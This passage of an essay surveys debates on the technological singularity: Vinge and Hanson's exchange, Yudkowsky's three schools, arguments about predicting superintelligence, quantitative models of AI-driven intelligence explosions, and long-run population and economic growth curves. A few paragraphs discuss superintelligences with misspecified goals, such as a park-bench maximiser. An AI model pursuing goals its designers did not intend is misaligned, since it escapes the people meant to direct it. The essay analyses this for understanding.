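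Hanson, who also thought that diminishing returns would hold back runaway improvement, wanted Vinge to defend his view of the pace. Vinge ranked several scenarios by likelihood, with a very rapid transition first, but said that his two points did not specify what the later world would be like. On 16 September Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had concluded that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

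### Yudkowsky's three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had also taken part in 1998, later complained that people were still mixing up different ideas of the singularity. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he divided these ideas into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerating change** | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
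| **Event horizon** | Minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what they would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| **Intelligence explosion** | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | This feedback quickly produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends the steady doubling of computing capacity to 2099 and expects smarter-than-human AI long before then. They are trying to outguess that AI, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. They also assume that the pace set by human engineers will continue after machines take over the engineering, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim.

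The event horizon claim also conflicts with the intelligence explosion claim. If the future after superhuman AI were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could know that the AI would go on to improve itself, so at most one of the strong claims can be true. Sam Altman's 2025 essay used the language of two schools when it described both an event horizon and a smooth curve. The essay is consistent only if he did not mean both in their strong versions.

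### Predicting the win without the moves

The case for absolute unpredictability relies on a comparison with chess. To know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns this into a short proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

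The proof concerns exact and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people might still do better than chance, and that they can often predict a result without the steps that lead to it. Suppose an amateur has an even chance of guessing each of a champion's moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting 40 moves in a row right is about one in a trillion. The result of the game is much easier to predict. The usual rating formula in chess is

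expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the stronger player's lead in rating points, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is about 0.99. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)*, Kasparov said he didn't think the top players still played against machines, because "you know the outcome".

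Yudkowsky used an imaginary chess program to explain how someone can predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves. For every position, an amateur writes down the probability that Kasparov would make each legal move, and the program chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. The amateur's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the amateur can easily beat the program and would lose to Kasparov. A move that the amateur thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the program makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something that the amateur missed. The forecast of the result depends on knowing that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

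In chess, forecasters know the rules, the players' goal and their past results. They may know none of these things about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure it won't knock the board over. Nobody has a list of legal moves for a mind that can act anywhere in the world. If forecasters also don't know what it wants, they can predict from its capability only that it will probably succeed.

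Yampolskiy concluded that completely safe AI is impossible because AI is unpredictable, but the proof alone does not show this. Engineers who build a chess program that can output only legal moves know it will never make an illegal one, even if they cannot predict which move it will choose. Outside chess, the hard part is writing down which actions are safe and building a system that cannot take any others.

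### Limits, competition and goals

Some predictions do not depend on understanding the new minds. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's commentators, noted that predicting something rarely means being certain of it. Before the 1996 American presidential election, people could reasonably give Bill Clinton a high probability of beating Bob Dole without being sure he would. Nielsen suggested starting with what physics rules out. One of several reasons to think that no mind will ever send signals faster than light is that it could then also send messages into the past.

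New limits can also come from old theories. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have likewise proved that some problems take so long to solve that no ordinary computer can manage even modestly sized cases in practice, whatever program it runs.

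Yampolskiy quotes the objection that people in the tenth century could not have imagined what people in the twentieth could do, though both had the same kind of brain. There is also no obvious reason why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of nature. Auguste Comte wrongly claimed that we could never learn the chemistry of the stars, but he was reasoning from the instruments of his time. Well-tested laws are a safer basis for prediction. If the speed of light remains a limit, nothing that leaves Earth can reach the nearest star in less than about four years. That prediction should hold for any superintelligence, though we can infer little from it about how people on Earth would live.

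Competition might allow more detailed predictions. Bostrom expected that if several independent agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. For example, agents that wasted most of their energy would tend to lose to those that did not, so a forecaster could expect the survivors to be efficient without knowing how they worked. But Bostrom suspected there might be only one dominant agent, with no rivals to keep it efficient.

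The philosopher Max More thought a superintelligence would depend on the rest of the economy. It would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and get slower people and organisations to cooperate. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge thought it plausible that such minds would soon have their own infrastructure, and More's prediction would become much weaker once they did.

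Forecasters can sometimes predict a system's large-scale behaviour even when they can't predict its details. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that this is true of some processes whose details nobody can calculate by a shortcut. Similarly, a forecaster might expect a mind to gather energy without knowing its goal, because energy is useful for almost any goal.

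Bostrom hoped that the goals of superintelligences would make much more detailed predictions possible. People will create the first superintelligences, so they may be able to influence their values. If only a few sets of values are plausible, the future may have only a few "tracks", each leading to the state of the world that best satisfies one set. Even then, it might be hard to work out what that state would be, and harder to imagine living in it. The prediction also assumes that designers give superintelligences the values they intend, and Bostrom accepted that a serious mistake could prevent this. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to make as many park benches as possible.

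People who don't know a superintelligence's goals can list what it might do but have little evidence for choosing between the possibilities. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) lists reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone and rates how likely each is. One reason, rated "moderate probability", is that they would leave our universe. Another is that they would decide no goal has any value and stop acting. Yudkowsky said these ratings were educated guesses. In Finney and colleagues' debate, Mitchell Porter joked that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

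## How feedback can turn steady growth into runaway growth

The usual reason to expect a threshold in AI is I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an "ultraintelligent machine", better than people at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

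The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left one step implicit: each new machine must design a better one. Even if each one does, the gains could shrink. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 50% better, which designs one that is 25% better, then 12.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none reaches 2.4 times the level of the first. An intelligence explosion, meaning runaway growth in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research, happens only if each improvement leads to enough further improvement.

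### The critical value

A small model shows how much is enough. Let R be all the research anyone has done on AI so far, and A the capability that it has produced. Suppose that

A = R^r

and that AI now does all the research, at a rate equal to its capability:

dR/dt = A

The exponent r is the feedback strength, or how much further improvement each improvement causes. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who defines r as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

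If r is 1, doubling R doubles A, so AI does research twice as fast. The next doubling of R requires twice as much research as the last, so it takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If r is 1.2, doubling R multiplies A by 2^1.2, or about 2.30. AI then has twice as much research to do but works 2.30 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If r is 0.8, AI works only about 1.74 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 1.15 times as long. In general, each doubling of R takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The critical value is therefore r = 1, with runaway growth above it and slowing growth below it.

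The table shows the total time in years if the first doubling takes one year.

| Feedback strength | 5 doublings of R | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 6.7 | 20 | 101 | No end date |
| r = 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | No end date |
| r = 1.2 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

Twenty doublings take about seven years in one case and a century in another. But the first two doublings take 1.9, 2.0 or 2.1 years, depending on the case, so a forecaster with rough data could not tell the cases apart. Ord similarly warns that growth near the border is extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI capability are noisy.

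In this model, a threshold could end a long, steady trend. While people do the research, R grows with budgets and hiring, whatever A is. If R doubles every two years, A doubles r times every two years, and the trend is steady whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. Whether r is above or below 1 matters only once AI does the research itself, so decades of steady progress are no evidence that r is below 1.

### A faster pace without runaway growth

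At present AI does part of the research and people do the rest. A second model covers this case, though it is only an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose people working alone would make progress at a pace of 1, and AI's help adds a share g of whatever the current pace is. Then

pace = 1 + g × pace, so pace = 1/(1 − g)

With g = 0.5, AI first adds half of the original pace. The faster progress yields better AI, which adds another quarter, then an eighth, and so on, and the pace levels off at twice the original. If g is 0.2, the pace settles at 1.25 times the original, and if g is 0.9, it settles at 10 times. The pace grows without limit only if g reaches 1.

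METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on some tasks. A doubled pace is a change of slope, and it does not by itself show that a feedback loop has passed its critical value.

A change of slope can look like runaway growth while it is happening. If AI takes over more of the work each year, so that g rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the pace rises from 1 to 1.4, 2 and 2.5. Each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, until g stops rising. Ord describes a similar sequence, in which exponential growth at human speed gives way to a period of rising growth rates as AI takes over the research, then to faster exponential growth, and finally to a plateau.

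A large speed-up would be dangerous even if it never led to runaway growth. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of human-paced progress every year.

### Three feedback loops

Good wrote about machines in general, but Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can improve its successors. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and better ways to use existing computing power. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, it helps make more of them.

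The software loop is the quickest because a company can use an improved system to work on the next improvement almost immediately. A better chip has to be manufactured first, and making more chips may require new factories, which take years to build.

The chip production loop would need money as well as ideas. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an example in which a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human knowledge worker. The chip might then earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would attract trillions of dollars of investment in more chips. Earnings would stay that high only if the price of the work didn't fall once chips could do it in bulk, and competition would probably lower it.

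The loops also strengthen one another. With a fixed stock of chips, a software loop with r = 0.8 slows down, but a growing stock would let AI do more research each year and might prevent the slowdown. An estimate of r for software alone therefore understates the feedback in the whole industry.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers can estimate r from historical data. When research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If total research effort doubles every three years and the efficiency of AI software doubles every two, r is 1.5.

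Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew, which implies an r above 1. Davidson has put the chance of a software-only acceleration at roughly 65%.

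*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a longer assessment, published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It relies on estimates of r that Ho and Whitfill made in 2025 for three subfields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the ranges that Ho and Whitfill thought 90% likely to contain the true value are much wider: about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three ranges include values below 1, at which growth would not run away, so the estimates support runaway growth but don't establish it.

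Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate if AI took over all the research and r stayed at the average of these estimates. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. In their calculation, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now. This assumes that nothing else slows progress.

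The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Companies used rapidly growing amounts of computing power during the years the data cover, and some of the progress credited to better software may depend on that growth. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Counting authors also misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

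It isn't even clear what A should measure. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to weigh cheaper AI against more capable AI, and the existing estimates of r concern training efficiency. Ord notes that models based on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He considers these models a rough lower bound, because AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent.

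Whether growth looks steady or exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in rating points, but each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

Papers also use the letter r for different exponents. Ord writes the model as dA/dt = kA^r. The critical value is still 1, but r = 1.2 in the model given earlier corresponds to r of about 1.17 in Ord's version.

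### When the easy gains run out

Since the debate with Vinge, Robin Hanson's main objection to an intelligence explosion has been that easy gains run out. Designers make the easiest and most obvious improvements first, so later ones take more work, and a cleverer designer may only maintain the same pace of improvement. Findings cited by Chan and colleagues support him. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

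However, diminishing returns can be strong without preventing runaway growth. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of software = c × (workforce)^λ / (software level)^β

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives β = 1.01 and λ = 1.40. If software doubled in quality, the same workforce would improve it at only about half the previous percentage rate. But after full automation, the better software also acts as twice as many researchers, which multiplies the rate by about 2.6. Together, the two effects make the rate about 1.3 times as high. For this equation, r is λ divided by β, or about 1.4.

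The result depends on that factor of 2.6, which the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam disputed in October 2026 in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the two effects would almost exactly cancel and growth would slow slightly.

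Assuming a lower λ for the past would also mean lowering β, since steady growth is mainly evidence of their ratio. With λ = 1 and the same r, a tenfold acceleration would still happen, but after about 23 months instead of 17. Naam's objection is more serious if it applies only to the future, so that AI agents add less to one another's work than human researchers did while ideas get harder to find as quickly as before.

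Chan and colleagues expect an automated workforce equivalent to about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They start from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) that OpenAI can generate a day. They divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens an AI agent uses on tasks that take a human researcher up to a day. They assume that AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

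Naam replies that such a figure counts how many AI researchers someone could run, not what each would contribute. The experiments he reviewed suggest that adding agents helps a lot with finishing many separate jobs but much less with solving harder problems. Gains on harder problems often rise only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 agents helps no more than going from 100 to 1,000. Such gains would be too small to sustain runaway growth if each doubling of efficiency needed a fixed percentage more research. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly objects that adding agents and computing power produces more and more loss and repetition.

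In 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in an 88-hour run with around 10,000 agents working at once. This shows that a large team of agents can solve a very hard problem, but not how much worse 1,000 would have done. AI research includes many separate jobs, such as testing a hundred possible changes to a training method, and extra agents should help more with these than with a single proof.

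Luis Garicano and Alex Imas side with Hanson. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but one could still happen if AI gets better at finding ideas faster than the ideas get harder to find.

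### Experiments, data and tasks that AI cannot do

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. How much this slows progress depends on how large the experiments must be. If they must grow in step with the largest training runs to be informative, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Better algorithms would not remove this limit, because they make experiments and training runs equally more efficient.

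Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by running small experiments and extrapolating. They can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and further research might improve the method. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present pace. AI can make its own data where it can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of a model that writes many mathematics problems and keeps only those whose solutions are correct. In biology, checking the answers may require slow and expensive experiments.

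AI research may be closer to mathematics in this respect, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this similarity to argue that AI will soon match the best human AI researchers. He expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it works about ten times as fast and never stops.

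In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (November 2026), Hanson attributed AI's fast gains in mathematics and coding to the ease of checking results there, and doubted that this success would carry over to other fields. He bet that clever people mostly have better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks for learning. If intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, developers may have to work on each one. That would limit the effect of an intelligence explosion on the rest of the economy, but it would stop the software loop itself only if AI research needs skills that AI cannot learn by practising on tasks with checkable answers.

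A few tasks that AI can't do could hold back the rest. Suppose a research project takes people ten weeks, and AI learns to do nine weeks' worth of it instantly. The project still takes one week, so research can go at most ten times as fast until somebody automates the remaining part. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones studied this effect in a 2019 model of growth. They found that automating invention produces runaway growth only if the automation is complete, as *What if we could automate invention?* (New Things Under the Sun, 2022) explains. If people still have to do important parts, growth can stay steady.

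Their result assumes that AI will remain unable to do important tasks. Davidson and three economists found in 2026 that the feedback loops can produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough in both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues cite this finding in reply but concede that there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

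### The time each generation takes

The equations so far treat feedback as instant, as if AI became slightly better at research every second. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI model before using it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

Suppose each generation takes three months and is twice as capable as the last. Capability then grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential, with a constant doubling time. Growth runs away only if the generations get shorter or each improves on the last by an increasing factor. Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity on a finite date if the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, however large the improvements become.

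In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop in which each generation is shorter than the last. In his example, the researchers are AIs that double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and finish the next in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Even an endless series of these doublings would fit into four years. But making a new kind of chip takes time however fast anyone thinks, and each new generation of chips has taken more labour than the last.

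Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by improving the software tools around it, which may take only seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly because they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. He therefore thinks very fast exponential growth is plausible once the generation time has fallen as far as it can.

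### Physical ceilings

Nobody expects capability to become infinite. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Ord says growth could stop at several points, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data, all of which may be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

An explosion can start even if a ceiling limits how far it goes. Suppose r stays at 1.2 until R has doubled ten times and then drops. In the earlier table, this takes less than six years and multiplies capability by about 4,000. All earlier trends would be useless as a guide during those years, even though growth later levelled off. The objection is much stronger if the ceiling is close, for example if today's kinds of neural network have room for only two more doublings, but no one has measured how much room is left.

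### How far today's loop is from the critical value

In September 2026 Naam estimated, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam called this estimate tentative and asked for better data. If Naam's measure works like g in the second model, g is between 0.1 and 0.2. AI help would then raise the pace of research by only 11–25%, well short of the doubling that METR reported at Anthropic.

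Naam argues, in part, that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's internal records for the first seven months of 2026, its models succeeded without human help 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. An eight-hour project contains 32 tasks of that length. If success on each task were independent of the others and the model never corrected a mistake, it would complete all 32 less than once in a thousand attempts. Models do correct some of their mistakes, so the true figure must be higher, but long projects are clearly much harder than short ones.

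Naam also notes that OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose by only about 60%. If experiments rise as a power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, and doubling experiments would take about 1,000 times as many tokens. This is a poor measure of research, however, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, and AI may have helped researchers choose better ones.

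Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that the gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, but they disagree about how near that level is. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching it. They report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Naam expects a self-sustaining loop to need conceptual breakthroughs, which today's agents may be unable to supply even in large numbers.

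AI companies hold much of the data that could settle this. To estimate r better, Chan and colleagues want to know how the companies divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Ord suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times as well.

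## What long records of population and economic growth show

For most of history, the human population and the world economy both grew at a rising rate. Several researchers have fitted equations to these records to see whether the rise leads to a threshold. Many of the equations are versions of

growth rate = s × N^B

where N is the number of people, or the amount they produce, and s sets the pace. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth runs away and on paper becomes infinite on a definite date. With B = 1, for example, a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. In the model of AI research given earlier, B corresponds to r − 1, so its critical value is 0.

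### The doomsday curve of 1960

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois forecast in the journal Science that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They supposed that a larger human population would cope better with nature, and therefore grow faster, because people can communicate and work together. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up, because they compete for food.

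They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that fitted best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves. The date of 13 November comes from the 0.87, although the margin of error was 5.5 years either way.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
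|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Von Foerster's formula gives a population for 2020 that is more than three times the real one. It makes the population infinite on 13 November 2026, when there were about 8.3 billion people if growth continued at its recent pace after 2025. Von Foerster never expected an infinite population. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), he used the equation to get attention. He and his colleagues wanted society to control its population, which they thought meant reducing the average family to just above two children.

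World population stayed above the projected curve for more than thirty years. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists the *Science* items "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the projected doomsday in 2026, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But the growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, as the economist David Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

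To keep up with the curve, the population had to grow each year by 0.99 divided by the number of years left. The required rate was 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 14% in 2020. By 1980 the actual rate had fallen to about 1.8%. The growth rate fell below the curve's about twenty years before the population did, so a forecaster who compared only the totals in 1987 would have seen nothing wrong.

The close fit was also weaker evidence for the date than it seemed, because curves with very different dates can fit the same record. *End of the world in 2026?*, a later attempt to refit the curve, finds that the population stopped following it around 2000. It also finds that a curve with an exponent of 1.17 fits the record reasonably well but reaches infinity around 2100, more than seventy years later than the original curve.

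### Kremer's link between people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a reason why larger populations might grow faster. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a better plough design helps a hundred million farmers as easily as a hundred. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, doubling the population doubles the number of new ideas and the rate at which technology improves.

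Kremer combined this with the theory of Thomas Malthus, who argued that when people can grow more food, their numbers rise until they are as poor as before. If income per person always returns to the same level, population grows in step with technology. Because technology's growth rate is proportional to population, population's growth rate is too. This is the opening equation with B = 1, which is almost exactly what von Foerster's group had found.

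Kremer then estimated B from a population series going back a million years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, quotes two of Kremer's estimates, 1.03 and 1.22. The second uses data ending in 1960 and has a standard error of about 0.11, so it is far above the critical value of 0.

Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on the shape of the curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If larger populations have more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500, when Europeans were reconnecting the regions, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regions rank in the same order by size. This supports Kremer's mechanism, but there are only a few regions, and they also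 differed in crops, animals and climate.

The Malthusian half of the argument stopped holding in the twentieth century. Better medicine and food first cut death rates, which pushed population growth up to its peak. Then the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman favours an explanation by the economist Oded Galor, in which better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each one. Contraception and the move to cities also lowered birth rates.

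Births therefore fell without a world shortage of food, and mostly without the control mechanism that von Foerster had wanted, though China did limit family size by law. New ideas now made people richer instead of more numerous. Kremer's claim that more people have more ideas may still be true, but his feedback loop also requires new ideas to increase the population.

### Hanson's growth modes

Since people had stopped turning extra output into extra children, later researchers studied world output instead of population. Robin Hanson thought that the history of world output might be a series of exponential modes, each with its own constant doubling time, rather than one smoothly accelerating curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000), he fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years.

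He preferred a model with three modes of economic growth, in which each transition could be sudden or gradual. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
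| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

If the next mode speeds up by one of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson calculated that if a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before.

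Hanson suggested that a faster mode of growth might not be possible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That would make each transition a threshold and explain why nobody used the faster mode earlier. The new mode could also exist on a small scale long before it affected total growth. For example, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when the world economy took roughly a century to double. Forecasters could therefore look for a small part of the economy that already grows unusually fast. But Hanson added that such growth almost always slows once the size of the whole economy limits it.

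His estimate of the next doubling time depends heavily on the choice of model, and two models that fit the data almost equally well can give forecasts that differ by a factor of about a hundred. When he simply added four exponential terms together, the average error was 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that version, industry has a doubling time of 15 years, and a mode with a doubling time of 58 years comes between farming and industry. The next doubling time could then be anything from about 18 days to 4 years.

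Hanson revised his forecasts accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected the next growth mode to have a doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000, his estimate had fallen to days, although he wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century (Hanson 2000).

The dates of the next transition are even less certain. Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would multiply output by as much as an earlier mode had before giving way to the next. In his preferred model, estimates based on the two earlier economic modes gave dates of 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote. An estimate based on the growth of animal brains gave 2072. Other assumptions gave dates as late as 2162.

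Hanson also tested the method using only the data up to 1900. The four-term model then predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, very close to the actual 37-fold growth. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late, but its doubling time for industry was almost the same as with the full data. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

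The preferred model can now be checked against the years since 2000. In its equation, the growth rate at the middle of a transition is the average of the old and new rates, which works out at about 5.5% a year for 2020. According to Roodman's figures, the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Growth has not been speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

Even with a perfect fit, there have been too few transitions to estimate the range of possible speed-ups well. Hanson had only three speed-up factors, and one of them compares the growth of an economy with the growth of brains.

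### Roodman's random growth process

Roodman returned to a single accelerating curve but allowed for chance. His model is roughly

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + a random shock

where Y is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and δ (delta) allows for things such as wear and lost knowledge. The shocks matter because their effects last. A plague that delays an important invention also delays everything people would have built on it. When Roodman simulated twenty alternative histories from the same ancient starting point, one became infinite by 3000 BC and others had still not done so by AD 5000.

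His data begin in 10,000 BC, when about four million people each produced $400 a year in 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion in all. The data end in 2019, when total output was $73.6 trillion. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy therefore raises the part of growth that comes from feedback by almost half.

Starting from 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. In the model, the probability that this never happens is only about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible.

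The median changes with the data he used:

| Data | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2047 |
| Output from 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output from 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output from 10,000 BC, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| Population from 10,000 BC | 2175 (infinite population) |

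The fourth row gives reason for caution about these dates. Adding 19 years of data moved the median from 2031 to 2047, so the predicted threshold receded by 16 years, almost as fast as time passed. Hanson had earlier fitted a smooth accelerating curve of this kind to his own data, and it became infinite in 2004.

Roodman checked the model's fit by finding where each actual figure fell in the range the model predicted from earlier data. If the model were right, the figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles of that range. Instead, world output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was always above the 90th percentile, so it had grown faster than the model predicted. This suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break with the past. The four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles because recent growth was slower than the model predicted.

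He recognized that the equation must fail before 2047, when it predicts infinite output, because new inventions take time to spread and energy and other resources are limited. But he thought dismissing the result would be a mistake, because standard economics explains steady growth less well than people suppose. In the usual model, growth settles down because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. The model becomes unstable if it allows richer societies to invest more in technology, as they do in reality.

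An example from Roodman's essay shows how growth can accelerate when investment rises in proportion to output. Suppose output equals the level of technology multiplied by the amount of all other inputs, and both start at 1. After a generation of investment both reach 2, so output is 4. Investment is now four times as large, so in the next generation both rise by 4 instead of 1 and reach 6, and output is 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

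Roodman therefore took the infinity as a sign that the long-run path of the economy is unstable. He thought that if the old pattern continued, there would be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, but that output could also collapse.

### How far to trust the ancient figures

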